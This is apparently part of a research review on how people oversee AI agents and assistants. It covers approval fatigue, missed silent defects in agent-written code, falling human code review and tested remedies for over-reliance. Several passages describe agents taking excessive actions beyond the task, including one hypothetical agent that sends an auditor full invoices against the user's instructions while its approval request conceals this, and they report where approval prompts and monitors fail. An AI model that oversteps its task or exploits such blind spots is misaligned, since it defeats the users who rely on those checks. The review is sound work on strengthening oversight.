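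Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could allow an action, forbid it or ask to be consulted, and they chose to be consulted in 81% of the rules. They saw fewer prompts than the first group but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Fatigue is therefore unlikely to explain all careless approvals. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, though Yan did not test this.

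### What developers say they do

In surveys, many developers describe both lapses and active supervision. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected the agent when necessary. Checking some requests more closely than others is sensible as long as developers can recognise a risky one.

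*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Most (57%) said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command.

Wu and colleagues found no link between how much freedom developers gave agents and how many safeguards they used, which suggests that developers weren't replacing approval with other protections. Those who gave agents more freedom also often approved more actions without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

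Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review. These findings all rely on self-reports, and someone who has stopped noticing prompts is unlikely to report that accurately.

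### Whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Checking finished work is the other chance to catch an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose mistakes the researchers had planted. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it visibly failed an automatic check. In the other two, it passed the check but contained a defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

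Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. They went beyond the required check in 65 cases, but in 23 they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but did not notice the defect. They had rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects that remained. A log of their activity would have shown them supervising the agent, much as a camera would have shown Volvo's test drivers watching the obstacle.

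More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study was small and its tasks were short, but it is evidence against the idea that frequent users develop an instinct for when to step in. Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. That may reflect the feedback, practice or a suspicion that the tasks contained traps.

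People may pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator similarly watched the car less as soon as it stopped failing. However, the one-in-11 result comes from only six people, and 12 of 24 (50%) is not far above the overall rate of 39%.

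Supervising several tasks at once seems to make small errors easy to miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent to run three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study with 12 people, a clearer display of the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

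### Reviewing AI-written code at work

In a company, people may check less simply because there is more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before it is added.

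The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. In total, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests tripled. This suggests that these shares fell because reviewers ran out of time, rather than because they lost interest or grew more trusting, although a reviewer can also read code carefully and approve it without comment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code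 agents produce.

At this company, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But another study, cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that developers accepted changes co-written with AI faster and commented on them less. Review practice probably differs a good deal between projects.

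He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so a change with a defect that no reviewer or customer has noticed yet still counts as a success in these records.

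## Which remedies reduce over-reliance on AI

When users trusted an AI assistant highly, giving them a reason to doubt its answer cut the share of wrong answers they accepted from 56% to 42%. Several other remedies had no clear effect, and the remedies that worked usually took extra time. Researchers have tested nearly all of these remedies in single sessions, most lasting an hour or less, which is too short to show whether people get used to them.

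### Help that adapts to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested an assistant that gives different help depending on how much the user trusts it. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing simulated patients.

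Trust ratings predicted how people treated the next piece of advice. When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, but 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, and 40% otherwise.

The remedy depends on the user's last rating. If it was 4 or lower, the assistant adds a short explanation supporting its answer. If it was 9 or 10, the assistant adds a counter-explanation, which gives one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For ratings in between, users see only the answer and the confidence.

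The researchers first used a simulated AI whose accuracy they controlled, then repeated the test on science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The model worked through each question ten times, and its most common answer became its advice. If any attempt reached the other answer, the reasoning from that attempt could serve as the counter-explanation. Thirty people used the adaptive version, and 30 used a version that never changed.

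| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, trust 9 or 10 | 56% | 42% |
| Right answers rejected, trust 4 or lower | 65% | 44% |
| Final answers correct, trust at either extreme | 58% | 68% |

With the simulated AI, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance among high-trust users in all three set-ups. In at least one set-up, these users also rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, so they were not simply becoming more suspicious.

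Counter-explanations helped less when everyone saw them every time. With an overconfident AI, high-trust users who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help either. But making high-trust users wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced over-reliance, even though they received no new information.

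These figures compare moments when users reported high trust, rather than whole groups. A counter-explanation may change who later reports high trust, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not come from similar users.

A more practical difficulty is that the assistant has to know how much the user trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few people would do in ordinary use. The researchers therefore tried to estimate it from the history of each session. One method was a running average, much like those in Strickland and colleagues' model:

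new estimate = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

A running average estimates trust from past outcomes, each counted as 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest outcome counts. This estimate had a correlation of 0.43 with reported trust, and the best of the five methods reached 0.51. None was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. A running average also requires feedback on whether the assistant's answers were right, which is often missing in everyday use.

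Users whose high trust in an assistant is justified gain little from doubts about every answer. *Adjust for Trust* suggests comparing users' trust with the assistant's actual reliability, but that reliability is often unknown for the task at hand.

### Deciding first, waiting and answering questions

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. For example, they may have to commit to their own answer first or wait before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

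Deciding first is not enough by itself to prevent over-reliance. Everyone in *Adjust for Trust* answered before seeing the advice, but when the unchanging assistant gave a wrong answer that differed from their own, high-trust users still switched to it 56% of the time. The participants in Jones and colleagues' persuasion experiments had also answered first.

Other tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of the recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can increase over-reliance in some settings.

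*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. The study gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft prepared in advance by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

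Before giving their final judgement, some participants had to state the assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered questions about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered what-if questions missed the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected good drafts or how demanding they found the work. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who asks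 users which remedy they prefer could choose the worse one.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, seems to contradict the first. It links the questions about assumptions to less accurate judgements than in the control group. But it also shows better accuracy on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw results show worse. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements in this analysis. If so, it would be evidence that the questions do help.

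### Stated uncertainty

Showing people how uncertain an AI's answer is can make them check it less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them an AI answer to each. Half the AI answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. Another saw a separate score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw each word shaded by the model's uncertainty about it. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

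None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than the control group did. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also checked outside sources less, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead.

The score for a word measures how likely the model was to write it, so false statements can have high scores. Villavicencio and colleagues kept answers in which the model was confident but wrong, because current models often produce them. Uncertainty displays in cars can also show high confidence when the system is wrong.

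How an AI words its uncertainty may also matter. In earlier research that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while a more impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

General warnings lower trust without necessarily changing decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that risk warnings made people trust language models less for health information, but did not change how confident people were in their decisions about when to rely on the models. Neither measure shows how many wrong answers people would have accepted.

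### Explanations and sources

An explanation is useful if it makes an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. A fluent explanation that is hard to check may only make an error seem less likely and so give the user less reason to check.

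Suppose a tenant reads in an AI assistant's answer that her contract lets her leave after six months. She can check this in a few seconds if the answer includes the quoted clause and its page number. A general explanation of how such contracts usually work would give her more to read, and she would still have to find the clause.

Providing sources can fail in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A citation may therefore mislead users who take it as proof instead of opening it.

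### Training with errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for over-reliance. One way is to let them see it make mistakes in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the risk of following a wrong one.

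No comparable experiment with current AI assistants or agents seems to exist. The closest is Dissanayake and colleagues' study of coding agents, in which participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. But their average confidence on the tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that seeing the agent visibly fail did not help participants overall. They fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before a visible failure and 40% of those they met after one, so the apparent benefit on the next task was too brief to raise the overall rate. Better checking may also take time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code.

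### Planted test errors

A company could also keep testing people while they work. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. An AI agent could occasionally show its user a fake harmful request, block it if the user approves it, and then explain what was wrong.

Planting errors would let users see failures more often. If one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful, a user who sees 1,000 requests will see about one harmful request. If ten fake harmful requests were added, she would see about 11. She would also get feedback on the fakes, which users of agents seldom get on real errors.

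Her employer could use the results to estimate how well she checks, though only roughly at first. If she caught four of ten fakes, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. If she caught 40 of 100, the range would narrow to 30% to 50%.

Nobody appears to have measured whether such tests reduce over-reliance on current AI systems. Anthropic's study of approval prompts did not measure whether the planted command made testers more careful afterwards. If Dissanayake and colleagues are right that alertness fades after one trouble-free task, the tests would have to be frequent. Frequent tests would take time and might make people distrust a good agent. Users might also learn to recognise the tests, much as Autopilot drivers learned the timing of their reminders.

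### Reviewing an agent's plan

Reviewing one plan is less tiring than approving 50 actions, but people are poor at spotting bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and choosing a travel itinerary. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could supervise and correct its actions, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed.

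Letting people edit the plans did not help them match their trust to the plans' quality. Those who could not edit said they trusted flawed and good plans equally often, about 87% of the time. This is partly understandable, because one of the flawed plans still led to the right result about three-quarters of the time. But the worst plan never worked unless someone edited it, and 80% to 89% of people in these groups still trusted it.

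Only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit that plan fixed it. Editing also made some of the good plans worse. On one task, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan, but only 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it.

Reviewing a plan also cannot catch mistakes the agent makes later. On the travel task, the plan was good but the agent often picked the wrong itinerary. When nobody supervised its actions, 3% to 6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 22% to 23% when people did. Editing the plan and supervising the agent both made the work more demanding.

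### More informative approval prompts

An approval prompt may describe an action accurately but omit what makes it harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the report contains the full invoices.

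*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts for decisions like this. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in about 20 minutes.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
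| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, plus a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the user would read in the last prompt that the agent built the report from the full invoices and is about to send it to the auditor. The user would have to decide whether this broke their instructions.

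Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. The consequence statement also did no better than the log when an unsafe request depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each prompt.

The better prompts may have large drawbacks when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are unsafe, and people approve them at the same rates as in the experiment. With the fullest prompt, people would reject about three more unsafe requests than with the short description, but they would also reject about 58 more safe ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. In practice, people who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably become quicker and less careful.

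The prompt also depends on a monitor that tracks what the agent has done. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, and users would get no help with the ones it missed. When Hossain and colleagues set it to block actions automatically, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. An automatic block may be more useful than a better prompt, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

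Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user could undo an action. This might help people save their attention for permanent harm, but the proposal is based on interviews and a survey and has not been tested as a remedy.

### Fewer prompts

Showing people fewer approval prompts saves time but does not necessarily make them better at judging the ones that remain. In Yan's simulated day of email and travel, a language model screened the assistant's 18 actions for one group of 44 people. It approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task.

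These users blocked 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who had to approve all 18. They spent 120 seconds on decisions versus 142, and allowed 97% of the necessary actions versus 94%.

Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so screening could help more over a full working day. But screening depends on the model's accuracy, because users never see a harmful action that the model approves. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested fewer and more informative prompts together, because each study changed only the number of prompts or only their content.

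### Summaries of what an agent did

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a clearer display that added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to the usual step-by-step record of the agent's work. Twelve people judged answers with and without the checklist.

The 12 participants were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the added checklist, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. With the checklist, they took 230 seconds instead of 271 when they correctly identified a wrong answer. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

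The checklist repeated some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Participants in an earlier part of the study often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, but they took longer with the list and the tasks differed between designs.

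### How the remedies compare

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Researchers learned how drivers adapted to reminders only by filming the drivers for a month. None of the remedies in the table has had a comparable test.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Effect on over-reliance | Side effect | Length of test |
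|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-explanations when trust is high | *Adjust for Trust* | Wrong answers accepted fell from 56% to 42% | Users must keep reporting their trust | One session, 30 problems |
| Ten-second wait when trust is high | *Adjust for Trust* | Reduced | Delay | One session, 30 problems |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues | No significant difference from control | No clear increase in workload | About an hour |
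| Uncertainty shown for each word | Villavicencio and colleagues | More agreement with the AI, no reliable gain in accuracy | None clearly measured | One session, eight questions |
| Uncertainty shown for each reasoning step | Villavicencio and colleagues | No reliable gain in accuracy | Less checking of outside sources | One session, eight questions |
| Explanations | Five experiments cited in *AI Watchdog* | Reduced only if checking is easier than doing the task | Can make wrong answers more convincing | Short experiments |
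| Experience of errors | Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but practice may explain this | Probably more time per task | One session, six tasks |
| Planted test errors | None with current AI | Unknown | Probably extra work and needless distrust | Untested |
| Editing an agent's plan | *Plan-Then-Execute* | No better match between trust and plan quality | Damaged good plans, more demanding | 30 to 40 minutes |
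| More informative prompts | Hossain and colleagues | Unsafe requests approved fell from 55% to 24% | Twice the time, slightly more safe requests rejected | About 20 minutes |
| Fewer prompts, screened by a model | Yan | Excessive actions blocked: 54%, compared with 60% | Saved time, but users rely on the screening | About 11 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No meaningful change in accuracy | More confidence in wrong answers | About an hour |
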